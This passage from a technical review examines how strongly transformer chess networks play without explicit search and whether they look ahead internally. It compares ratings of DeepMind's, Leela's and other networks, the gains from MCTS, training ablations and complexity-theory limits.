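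The team ran 1,000 tests on its own selection of puzzles and took DeepMind's results from a chart in the paper, so the networks were not tested on the same set. Puzzle accuracy can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported 1,000-game matches between its networks and DeepMind's 270M network. Monroe also develops Leela's transformers. The paper's largest network, with 243 million parameters, was rated 2347 with its policy and 2385 with its value output. The policy needed a thirtieth of the computation that DeepMind's network uses per move.

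Their paper also shows how much a rating can depend on the tournament. It lists AlphaZero's ratings as 1620 for the policy network and 1853 for the value network, copied from the DeepMind paper, apparently from an early version. The current version of the DeepMind paper gives 1777 and 1992. These differences of about 150 points are far larger than the margins of error in either version.

### How Chessformer works

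Monroe and Chalmers called their design the Chessformer. Like other Leela transformers, it treats each square as a token. In the 2026 version, each token records the piece on its square in the current position and the seven before it, and the board is always shown from the perspective of the player to move.

The main innovation lies in how the squares exchange information. In a standard transformer, each attention head gives every pair of tokens a score based on their content, and a higher score lets more information pass. Chessformer adds a term for geometry. For information passing from square j to square i, the score is

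s_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d + b_ij

Here q_i is a vector the network computes from the activations on square i to represent what information is relevant to that square, k_j is a vector representing the information available from square j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The added term b_ij depends on the relationship between the two squares in the current position. To calculate it, the network compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix a set of learned 64-by-64 templates. Monroe and colleagues call this Geometric Attention Bias.

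In one example, a white rook stands on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. The content part of the attention score is high for important pieces across the board, while the geometric part is high for squares a rook's move away from c1. Together they direct the rook's attention to the knight. In another head, the geometric part covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame.

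For the policy output, the network gives each square one vector as a starting point and another as a destination. Comparing every start with every destination produces a 64-by-64 table that covers all moves but doesn't specify which piece a pawn promotes to.

Monroe and colleagues found that the geometric term added 83 Elo points over a simple encoding of each square's position in small networks with about 4 million parameters. This is better evidence for the design than Chessformer's lead over DeepMind's network, because those two networks also differ in their training data. Chessformer learned from games that Leela played against itself with MCTS.

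Monroe and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's network handles geometry badly because it uses rotary encodings, which weaken attention between tokens that are far apart in the written description of the board. Attention would be weakened most between opposite corners, even though a bishop can move directly from one to the other. But Ruoss and colleagues report that the network uses learned position encodings, which don't have this built-in weakening, so this part of the argument may rest on a misunderstanding.

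### The strongest searchless network

In the 2026 paper's new tournament, each pair of players played 200 games. The main entrant, Leela-CF, is the 191-million-parameter network that the Leela team released as BT4. For players that evaluate each move separately, the computation figures assume 20 legal moves per position.

| Searchless player | Rating | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
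| Leela-CF, value | 2466 ± 36 | 152 |
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 7.6 |
| DeepMind 270M | 2299 ± 36 | 427 |
| Convolutional Leela, value | 2168 ± 36 | 249 |
| Convolutional Leela, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 12.5 |

Leela-CF's rating of 2466 using its value output appears to be the highest published for a searchless player on this scale. It is rated 167 points above DeepMind's network, so it would be expected to score about 72 percent against it. Its lead over T82's value network, rated 2418 in the earlier tournament, is less certain because the margins of error overlap and the opponents were different.

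The best result for a player that uses a single forward pass comes from a version of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues trained further through self-play without search. It gained about 17 points over the original's 2374, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. They caution that the gain is probably somewhat inflated because they picked the best of many training runs.

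A newer Leela network, BT5, may have an even stronger policy. In *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, a December 2025 thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Kolby Mcgowan wrote that BT5 was weaker than BT4 when both used search and that policy was "the only thing it is good at". The thread includes no rating for BT5 without search.

### Whether "grandmaster" is the right word

The international chess federation, FIDE, awards the grandmaster title to players who reach a rating of 2500 and meet further requirements in "classical" games, which can last for hours. A Lichess blitz rating of 2895 doesn't translate directly into a FIDE rating, and the available conversions are rough guesses.

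*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* estimates that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, which would put the network, rated 2895 on Lichess, at about 2600 to 2700. But the gap may be wider at the top. Magnus Carlsen's best Lichess rating is 500 points above his best FIDE rating, and subtracting that much would leave the network just under 2400. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) suggests that 2895 is equivalent to about 2500 over the board. He also thought the human opponents were not very strong, based on the few games in DeepMind's paper.

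Results against known grandmasters would be better evidence. In the comments on the LessWrong post, the DeepMind researchers reported that their program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against people, and the post's author withdrew his doubts. If two players are equally strong and never draw, a given player has a 1 in 64 chance of winning six games in a row, so the 6–0 result is impressive. But the program played several grandmasters, and the researchers did not publish the full results.

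Such a one-sided record also makes the rating imprecise. The Elo formula puts the network about 900 points above its average opponent if it won all the other 363 games, but only about 590 points above if 20 of them were draws.

Sadler played a 101-game match against a similar player, an earlier Leela network that looked at most one half-move ahead, and scored 78 percent. He put its strength at 2450 to 2550, though he called it unreliable, and guessed that DeepMind's network was about as strong. He expected a match against a more recent Leela network to be much closer.

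Blitz favours the network because only a human opponent can use extra time to check a sacrifice and find the refutation, so the network's results against people would probably be worse in classical games. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" partly for this reason. They point out that the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz, apart from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, and that nobody has evaluated one of these networks at classical time controls. Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim of grandmaster strength to human opponents.

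The evidence supports the claim that the 270M network plays blitz against people on Lichess at about the level of a grandmaster. One commenter on the LessWrong post, a regular Lichess player, said most grandmasters there are rated 2600 to 2800. Calling the network "grandmaster-level" without that qualification suggests all-round strength, which it has not shown in slow games and does not have against chess engines that use search.

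## How much strength search adds

Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela in their tournament in three forms each: the policy network alone, the value network alone, and both together with 400 MCTS simulations per move. Comparing these entries shows how much search adds when the network stays the same.

### The same networks with and without search

| Network | Policy alone | Value after each legal move | With 400 MCTS simulations |
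|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, AlphaZero is 693 rating points stronger than its policy alone, and Leela is 566 points stronger. Using the value output to score the position after each legal move adds 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Looking further ahead adds the remaining 478 and 440.

Leela with search is 559 points above DeepMind's 270M network, which corresponds to an expected score of

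1 / (1 + 10^(−559/400)) ≈ 0.96

In a 100-game match against Leela with search, the 270M network would score about 4 points, for example from 8 draws and 92 losses. Search accounts for most of this gap, because Leela's policy and the 270M network are equally strong when both play without search. Ruoss and colleagues did not try adding search to their network.

Search can also make up for a weaker network. AlphaZero's value network alone is about 300 Elo points weaker than the 270M network, but AlphaZero with search is 171 points stronger, which gives it an expected score of 73 percent against the 270M network. Their puzzle accuracy is nearly the same, at 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with search and 95.4 percent for the 270M network. A puzzle has a winning idea to find, whereas many positions in a game don't, and a mistake in any of them can worsen the result.

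Stockfish plays better when it can choose how to divide its search time. The Stockfish oracle, which spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including obviously bad ones, was rated 2711. When Stockfish had about the same total time (1.5 seconds per position) but could abandon bad moves early and look deeper into good ones, it was rated 2935. The labels that trained DeepMind's network therefore came from a weaker search than Stockfish could have done in the same time.

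Playing without search is not always faster. On opening positions, Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with search and 117 without it when its value network evaluated each legal move, because the researchers ran the network on one move at a time. Leela's policy network alone took 4 milliseconds, and DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network took 57.

### Diminishing returns from longer searches

A single comparison at 400 simulations doesn't show how the gain grows with more search, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested one network at five search budgets. The 6.3-million-parameter network learned by self-play, following AlphaZero's method, in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which could examine only a fixed number of positions.

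| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The ratings are on their own scale, so the 1658 can't be compared with the 270M network's 2299. Their margins of error are about 50 points. The first 100 simulations provide half of the 1,593-point gain, and each tenfold increase after that adds less. The last two rows may slightly understate the gain from search, because the program evaluated several positions in parallel to save time, which can make it choose less useful ones.

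A long search does not fully compensate for a weak network. Braun also trained a version with 13 times fewer parameters, which reached a rating of 2873 with 100,000 simulations. The full network was at least as strong with 1,000 simulations.

### What the gain implies about the network

Adding MCTS makes all three self-play networks stronger, so a forward pass does not contain everything that search finds. Training pushed the networks' policies to match the results of search, but the match is imperfect, and a search that uses the improved network can find things that earlier searches missed.

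The network could already be looking ahead internally and still gain from search. Braun's program was clearly looking ahead with 1,000 simulations, yet it gained 189 points when it went to 10,000. Similarly, a network that could look three half-moves ahead would still benefit from a program that looked ten half-moves ahead. Search may also recover correct moves that appear in the middle layers of Leela's network but not in its final output.

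Part of the gap may also exist because Leela's policy wasn't trained to play alone. Miłosz and colleagues point out that its training games were played with search, so they contain the positions that a stronger player reaches. Without search, the policy makes different mistakes and has to play on from the resulting positions. This mismatch probably explains little of the gap, since retraining the BT4 network to play without search gained only about 17 points. Better retraining might gain more, but the gain would have to be far larger to approach the hundreds of points that search adds.

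The rating gained by adding search can't show on its own whether a network already searches well internally or has learned very accurate patterns. A short explicit search should help less in either case.

### A language model that guides a search and writes one out

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested search with a network trained more like DeepMind's 270M network. Its multi-action-value model (MAV) is a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but it was trained only on text about four board games. MAV learned to list legal moves in a given chess position with Stockfish's value for each, and to name the best one. It also learned to write out the position that results from a move.

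Without search, MAV has a rating of 2923, compared with 2926 for the 270M network in the same tournament. The tournament's ratings are anchored to published ratings of Stockfish at reduced strength, so it is a coincidence that 2926 is close to the 270M network's Lichess rating of 2895.

In the first method, which Schultz and colleagues call external search, an MCTS program uses MAV to propose moves, evaluate positions and work out the position after each move. This is explicit search, even though MAV replaces the usual chess software that applies the rules. The rating rose to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3157 with 1,000 and 3209 with 2,000. The largest search added 286 points but took about 12 minutes per move.

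A search of 100 simulations adds only 65 rating points to MAV, compared with 798 for Braun's policy. MAV already estimates the value of every legal move, and its labels came from Stockfish searches that mostly lasted a second, so a short search may find little new. Either internal lookahead of a few moves or accurate pattern recognition would explain the small gain equally well. The comparison is loose because the rating scales differ. Schultz and colleagues also ran 16 simulations at a time and found that smaller batches played better.

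The second method uses a version of MAV trained further on a mixture in which 40 percent of the examples were search trees written as text. Each tree lists a few candidate moves, the positions they lead to and the values of the replies, followed by the minimax values passed back to the root. The training trees were up to three levels deep, with two to five moves at each branch.

During play, the prompt specifies the depth and breadth of the tree. The model writes the tree one token at a time and then chooses its move, with no outside program directing the search. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 test positions. In one example, the model initially ranked a move to d6 first. After exploring its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

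The baseline for this method is MAV without a written tree. Playing strength rose as the trees grew, up to four moves per branch and a depth of two, but Schultz and colleagues show the gain only as a curve. They stopped these games once one side had an advantage of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The results therefore measure only how well the model reaches winning positions.

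Schultz and colleagues call this method internal search, but it differs from a search inside a single forward pass. The model runs once for every token it writes, and each run can use the moves and values it has already written. This removes an obstacle that Hubinger and colleagues identified, the inability to save intermediate results. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a search when it is trained on examples of searches and can write out the steps. DeepMind's action-value network had no such examples and could not write out its steps.

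### DiffuSearch and predicted futures

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, also gave a network examples of future play, but theirs can revise its first move after drafting what comes next. They call the system DiffuSearch. For a position s₀, the main version learns to predict the sequence

a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃

Here a₀ is Stockfish's best move, s₁ is the resulting position, a₁ is Stockfish's best reply, and so on. The target is therefore a principal variation four half-moves long, with the intermediate positions included.

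The network learns by discrete diffusion. Training replaces some tokens in the sequence with blanks, and the network learns to restore them from the rest. The share of future tokens left visible varies from almost none to most of them.

At play time, the network receives the current position followed by blank tokens for the future. It fills in every token, keeps its most confident predictions, blanks the rest and predicts them again. After 20 rounds, the program plays the first move. The network generates the future positions itself, so they may be wrong or even impossible. It also predicts only one line, so this is closer to look-ahead than to a search that compares several lines.

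The searchless baselines are the three policies from Ruoss and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues retrained at a small scale. All the networks have about 7 million parameters. The ratings below are best compared within a column.

| Player | Trained on 10,000 games | Trained on 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1075 | 1467 |
| State-value | 1028 | 1078 |
| Action-value | 1294 | 1521 |
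| Cloned policy and value network with 100 MCTS simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

With 100,000 games, DiffuSearch gains 528 points over behavioural cloning and 474 over the action-value policy. It also beats the player with explicit search by 526 points, but that player is weak. MCTS added just 2 points to the cloned policy but 566 to Leela's. A search depends on its evaluations, and here they came from a value network that plays at only 1078. The result does not suggest that DiffuSearch would outperform explicit search with a good value network.

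The name DiffuSearch implies that the network gets stronger by working out good continuations. Ye and colleagues ran an experiment that casts doubt on this. They changed the futures in the training data and measured how often the network then chose Stockfish's move:

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
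| Random moves and the positions they really lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Random moves provide about 90 percent of the improvement, as long as the positions follow correctly from them. The network seems to benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board, including what the position looks like after its own best move. Most of the gain can't come from learning to find the opponent's best reply, because a random continuation contains no information about that reply.

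The network also could not have been relying on an accurate line of play in most positions. With 10,000 training games, the first position it predicted was the correct result of the predicted move only 37 percent of the time, and the third move it predicted matched Stockfish's choice less than 5 percent of the time. It still chose the best first move almost twice as often as behavioural cloning did.

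With 100,000 games, the predicted futures were much better. About 99 percent of the first predicted positions followed correctly from the move, and the opponent's reply matched Stockfish's choice 33 percent of the time. Useful look-ahead is more plausible in this network, but Ye and colleagues report the experiment with random futures only for the smaller dataset.

The large improvement appeared when the network both learned from consistent futures and could use its draft of the future to revise its first move. More computation can't explain the gain by itself, because training on the same kind of sequence with random moves and positions added only 0.6 percentage points. Including real futures in the training data wasn't enough either. A network that learned to predict the entire sequence at once agreed with Stockfish 20.6 percent of the time, slightly less than one that learned only the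 best move. A standard transformer that generated the sequence from left to right reached 27.4 percent, but it had to choose its first move before generating the rest.

### Planning in an embedding space

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess engine called SOLIS that also seems, from the paper's title, to plan inside a network. The network turns a position into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Training used 5 million positions from ChessBench, with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from each. It moved the points for two positions closer together if their chances of winning differed by less than 5 percentage points, and farther apart otherwise. The network never learned to predict a move or a future position.

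The researchers then averaged the embeddings of positions that were completely winning for White (μ_W) and for Black (μ_B). The direction from one average to the other is the "advantage vector":

v = (μ_W − μ_B) / ‖μ_W − μ_B‖

A position with embedding z has the score z · v, which measures how far the position lies in White's direction. This score serves the same purpose as a value network's output.

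To choose a move, SOLIS scores the position after each legal move and keeps the best few. It repeats this for the replies, up to five half-moves deep, and uses minimax to pick the first move. It is therefore an explicit search with an unusual evaluation. With three moves kept at each step and a depth of five, it examines at most 364 positions.

At a depth of five half-moves, SOLIS exceeds an Elo rating of 2500 in games against versions of Stockfish with limited strength. At a depth of two, the larger SOLIS network scored about 50% against versions set to between 2200 and 2300, so the three extra half-moves add roughly 250 Elo. These results show that a shallow search works well with this evaluation. They don't show how much of the strength comes from the embedding, because Hamara and colleagues did not test the engine without search.

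### Whether ordinary training leaves search undeveloped

DiffuSearch gives the best reason to think that training on action-values doesn't fully develop a network's ability to look ahead. Its network was the same size as the action-value network and trained on the same games, but it outplayed that network by 434 points with 10,000 games and 474 with 100,000, so more data didn't shrink the lead.

But both action-value networks trained on far less data than DeepMind's. DeepMind's 270M network is about 40 times larger than the better of the two and learned from 100 times as many games. It finished 412 points behind the Stockfish oracle in its tournament, while DiffuSearch finished 694 points behind the same version of Stockfish in a different one. Ordinary training on a large scale thus seems to produce a stronger player than DiffuSearch on a small scale. An action-value network might learn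 from billions of labels how moves change the board, in which case training it on future positions would add less, but nobody has tested this.

DiffuSearch and the trees MAV writes out also give the network more steps to choose a move. Even a network with a well-developed internal search for its 16 layers could improve if it ran repeatedly and built on its earlier results. The gains therefore show that extra computation helps when the network has learned to use it, but they don't show whether the ordinary network does a little internal search or none.

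A fairer test would train two large networks of the same size on the same positions, one to predict only action-values and the other to predict future positions as well. Both would then choose each move using the same number of forward passes, without writing out intermediate steps. If the second network were clearly stronger, training on action-values alone would have left some useful ability undeveloped. In the closest existing result, the network that predicted the whole future at once did slightly worse than behavioural cloning. This is only weak evidence against the idea that predicting future positions helps, because a 7-million-parameter network trained on 10,000 games may be too limited to benefit from the extra targets.

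## Effects of model size, depth and training data

Ruoss and colleagues trained many variants of their network, changing one feature at a time, such as the number of layers or the quality of the labels. They used the results to choose their design, but the results also provide indirect evidence about search. For most variants, they used a small network with 9 million parameters and eight layers, trained it on labels from 1 million games, and tested it on 1,000 puzzles.

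Small differences between these runs mean little. With 1,000 puzzles and an accuracy near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The default network, nominally the same in each experiment, also scores from 79.5 to 84.0 percent.

### Memorisation

Memorized positions can explain only a little of the network's strong play without search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions occur in the training data. Even if the 270M network solved all 133 of those puzzles from memory, its accuracy on the other 9,867 would be 95.3 percent, compared with 95.4 percent overall. In the test games, where 14.7 percent of the positions also occur in the training data, the network chose Stockfish's top move 69.4 percent of the time, according to the first version of the paper. Even if it matched Stockfish in every repeated position from memory, it would still have matched it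 in 64 percent of the new ones.

The network also has too few parameters to store its training labels individually, since there are about 57 labels per parameter. Its loss on the test games never began to rise during training, as it would have if the network had started to overfit.

With labels from only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, matching their training examples more and more closely while doing worse on new ones. That dataset had 17.4 million labels, so a standard-length training run went through each one about 295 times. With 100,000 games, a run went through each label about 30 times, and the overfitting disappeared.

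In another experiment, repeated positions also reduced puzzle accuracy, from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Ruoss and colleagues normally remove duplicate positions, but in this run they let each position appear as often as it does in real games, so the network saw common openings many times. They suggest that the network learned more from the greater variety of positions in the dataset without duplicates.

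These results rule out memorisation, but pattern recognition and search could explain them equally well. The overlap figures count only exact matches, so a position with the same mating attack as thousands of training games counts as new if a pawn is on a different square or there is an extra piece on the far side of the board. A network could solve such a puzzle by recognising the shared arrangement or by working out the moves.

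### Model size

Larger networks played better when all trained on the full 10 million games. The accuracies below come from the paper's first version.

| Network | Layers | Width | Tournament rating | Puzzle accuracy | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 85.5% | 64.2% |
| 136M | 8 | 1024 | 2259 | 92.1% | 68.5% |
| 270M | 16 | 1024 | 2299 | 93.5% | 69.4% |

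The 136M network differs from the 9M network only in width. Widening it added 234 Elo points for a 15-fold increase in parameters, or about 60 points per doubling. The 270M network differs from the 136M network only in depth, and doubling the number of layers from 8 to 16 added 40 points. If the network's strength came mainly from a search that continued from layer to layer, the eight extra layers should have produced an unusually large gain, but they added no more than an ordinary increase in size would. This is weak evidence against a long internal search. A short search might fit into the first eight layers and gain little from the other eight.

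At 40 to 60 points per doubling in size, the 270M network would need seven to ten more doublings, making it roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger, to close the 412-point gap with the Stockfish oracle. It would probably need to grow even more, because returns tend to diminish. The MAV language model has ten times as many parameters as the 270M network and was no stronger without search, though it also trained on different data.

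A better design can partly make up for a smaller network. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling the size of a network with about 6 million parameters raises its policy accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points. Replacing the simplest encoding of the squares' positions with a more flexible one raised accuracy by 1.83 points. The more flexible encoding makes it easier for the network to relate squares that a piece can move between, which would help with recognising patterns and looking ahead.

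### Depth with a fixed number of parameters

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. If a transformer can spread the steps of a search across its layers, as they suggest, a deeper network might be able to search further. The two versions of their paper report different puzzle accuracies:

| Layers | First version | Conference version |
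|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| 32 | – | 79.5% |

In both versions, accuracy stops improving at about eight layers. The differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers are within the margin of error.

In the conference version, the four-layer network is less accurate than the two-layer one. A four-layer network reached 76.2 percent in the first version, so the most likely explanation is that training went wrong in the conference version's run.

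A two-layer network solved more than half of the puzzles. It has only two rounds of attention in which to move information around the board, so it has very little capacity to work through a sequence of moves. Many of the puzzles therefore seem to be solvable without much calculation, which is plausible because some are very easy. Look-ahead is more likely to matter in the additional 20 percent or so that the eight-layer network solved. But recognising patterns can also take several layers. For example, a network may have to identify which pieces are pinned before it can recognise a combination that depends on the pin.

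Another weakness of the comparison is that the deeper networks are also narrower, to keep the number of parameters the same. A narrower network has less space to represent several lines of play at once, which could cancel any benefit from the extra steps of computation.

The useful depth also seems to grow with the amount of data. Ye and colleagues found that a plain transformer trained to copy Stockfish's moves stopped improving beyond two layers with 10,000 games and beyond four layers with 100,000. Ruoss and colleagues' networks, trained on 1 million games, stopped improving at about eight layers. The two teams used different training targets, so the trend is rough, but it suggests that the eight-layer limit may be due to the size of the dataset. DiffuSearch, which trained on future moves and positions, kept improving with more layers at both 10,000 and 100,000 games.

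A related effect occurs in Maia-3, a transformer that predicts the moves people would play at a given rating. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), raising the rating makes the same network rely more on its deeper attention layers. The paper compares this to a finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but the deeper layers could also hold more elaborate patterns that weaker players miss.

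### Better labels

If Stockfish has more time, it searches deeper, and its labels reflect more of what happens later in the game. Ruoss and colleagues increased the time for each label from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds:

| Stockfish's time per label | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 84.0% |
| 0.1 s | 85.4% |
| 0.2 s | 84.3% |
| 0.5 s | 83.3% |

Labeling the training positions with ten times as much Stockfish search made no measurable difference. The small network may have been unable to reproduce what the longer searches found, as would be expected if it does little or no search of its own. But the shorter searches were probably already good enough to label nearly all positions like those in the puzzles, since Stockfish solves 99.1 percent of the puzzles with 0.05 seconds per move. Longer searches might help more in quiet positions or with a larger network, but the researchers did not test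 either.

### Prediction targets

The prediction target made a much larger difference. The three policies score each move, score the position after each move, or copy Stockfish's choice. Ruoss and colleagues played them against each other, using 9M networks and setting the rating of behavioural cloning to zero:

| Policy | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
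| Action-value | +492 ± 31 | +252 ± 22 |
| State-value | +257 ± 23 | +264 ± 22 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0 ± 28 | 0 ± 24 |

When trained on the same games, the action-value policy was 235 Elo points stronger than the state-value policy, but it had about 30 times as many labels. The lead disappeared when each network was trained on 40 million labels.

With the state-value policy, the program makes each move on the board before running the network. This policy scored only 12 points higher than the action-value policy, which is within the margin of error, so the action-value network had apparently learned to work out what a move changes. That is equivalent to looking one half-move ahead, without considering the opponent's reply.

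Behavioural cloning was about 250 points weaker even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because its labels give only the best move, and they suspect that training on probabilities for all the moves would largely close the gap. Results from Leela's networks, whose policies are trained on such probabilities, partly support this. The policies of T82 and BT4 are only 126 and 92 points weaker than the same networks' value outputs. Behavioural cloning also uses much less computation, one forward pass per position instead of about 30.

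The behavioural-cloning network learned the rules of chess. Its first choice was legal in 99.5 percent of positions from the test games and 99.6 percent of puzzles, with no program filtering out illegal moves. Any network that looks ahead would need to represent which moves are possible. This test can't show whether the action-value network learned the rules. Its highest-scoring move was almost always illegal, but its training data contained no illegal moves, so it was never trained to give them low scores.

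### Loss functions and a convolutional network

How the network represented values had little effect on puzzle accuracy. It solved 83.0 percent of puzzles with the range of values divided into 16 bins and 83.7 percent with 256 bins. In the first version of the paper, a network trained with squared error loss to predict a single number solved 82.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for one that assigned probabilities to bins. However, the single-number network agreed with Stockfish's choice of move less often, 58.9 percent of the time compared with 62.3 percent.

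Farebrother and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with one-hot and smoothed labels. Smoothing brought the largest network's puzzle accuracy almost level with that of AlphaZero using 400 MCTS simulations. This took no extra layers and no extra search by Stockfish, so a better training method alone can nearly close a gap that might seem to come from the lack of search.

Convolutional networks can also play well without search. Monroe and colleagues tested a convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters on the same collection of puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, and it solved 82.1 percent with its policy output and 92.5 percent with its value output. Ruoss and colleagues' own convolutional network, which had eight layers and a design similar to AlphaZero's, solved only 17.3 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the transformer. However, they did little to adapt it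 to chess and expected a more specialised version to do far better. For example, they gave it the board as a single grid of numbers, while the Leela team's Chessformer has a separate input for each type of piece.

### How much search fits in 16 layers

With 30 legal moves at every turn, a full search tree four half-moves deep ends in 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. The 270M-parameter network uses 79 tokens with 1,024 activations each, or about 81,000 numbers after each layer, which is too few to store one number for each final position.

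The action-value policy scores one move per forward pass, so it would need to evaluate only the 27,000 final positions that follow from that move. This leaves about three activation values per position, and the same activations must also describe the current board. The network therefore can't be evaluating every continuation separately, even at this modest depth.

A selective search needs far less space. If the network searched two replies to the move, two answers to each and two further replies to those, it would represent 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions, with more than 5,000 activations available for each. A single line of the same depth would have only three positions. The network also would not need to represent each position in full, since a move changes only a few squares. In the puzzle with the knight move to g6, representing Black's capture and the rook move to h4 would be enough.

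An internal search that fits in this network would depend heavily on pattern recognition, because the network would have to pick the right two replies out of 30 before examining any of them. If it left out the one good defence, it would misjudge the move.

The number of layers is a less obvious limit. A search that needed one layer for each half-move could go at most 16 half-moves deep, and fewer if it also needed layers to evaluate the result. But a transformer can sometimes do better than one step per layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied a network that looks for a path through a graph, a set of points with one-way links between them. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

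L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps when it chooses the next point. Four layers allow 3 steps, five allow 5, and 16 allow 8,193. The distance grows quickly because each extra layer joins paths the network has already found. If it knows which points lie within two steps of every other point, it can combine two such paths to find everything within four steps.

Chess is harder partly because a chess network receives one position and has to work out which others can follow, while the network in the proof receives the whole graph as input. The proof also concerns only whether a path to the target exists. In chess, the opponent chooses every second move, so a winning plan has to work against every reply. The required width also grows with the number of points. Even the simplest network in the paper reserves four activations in every token for each point, which would limit a network with a width of 1,024 to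 about 250 points. The result shows that 16 layers do not by themselves prevent a deep search, but width would still be a serious constraint.

Training may also fail to find a search that the network is large enough to carry out. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can produce a graph search, but their proof covers only a two-layer network with carefully chosen examples and a first layer set by hand. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers had to plan a path without writing down intermediate steps. They solved most tasks that required planning three steps ahead, but their success fell rapidly with longer paths or more branches. On longer paths, they learned a useful local rule but never the full procedure. If chess networks have the same difficulty, they may learn to look a few moves ahead and rely on patterns beyond that.

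A network that runs repeatedly has an easier task. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out several search strategies, including a variant of MCTS. But the transformer performs only one step of the search at a time, and an outside system supplies the new branches and their values. This is closer to MAV writing out a search tree than to DeepMind's network, which scores a move in a single pass.

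### What complexity theory implies

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. To apply it to chess, researchers imagine the game on an n by n board, with more pieces as the board grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins such a game with perfect play takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

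In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the time for a forward pass grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The time needed for perfect chess play grows faster than that as the board gets larger. No single transformer of this kind can therefore play perfectly on boards of every size, whether it uses patterns, search or anything else.

Calculations with many dependent steps face a stricter limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier proof that places a forward pass in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of simple logic gates whose number grows polynomially with input size while the depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays fixed. The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much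 higher precision. Running the network separately on each legal move, as DeepMind's program does, does not avoid the limit. The passes don't use each other's results, so they add parallel work but no depth.

These theorems do not determine how well a network can play ordinary chess. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that they concern families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length, and that "constant depth" means the depth stays the same as the length increases. Ordinary chess has only one board size, so a circuit of small fixed depth could in principle contain a table of the best move for every possible position, although it would be far too large to build. The theorems also concern perfect play, and a network can make mistakes and still be very strong.

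Experiments by He and colleagues show how the limit can appear in practice. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of operations into one, where the order matters and each result depends on the one before. Networks that could not output intermediate results were accurate on short sequences but did no better than guessing on long ones. Those with more layers handled longer sequences before failing. An internal search in a chess network might similarly work for short tactical lines and fail on longer ones, with deeper networks handling longer lines. Ruoss and colleagues' depth experiment could not show whether this happens, because it reports only the overall accuracy on puzzles of all lengths.

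## Accuracy on long tactical lines

In a tactical puzzle, one side can win material or force checkmate, but only with a particular sequence of moves. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Results on longer puzzles may help show how far ahead, if at all, a network looks without explicit search.

### Accuracy by difficulty

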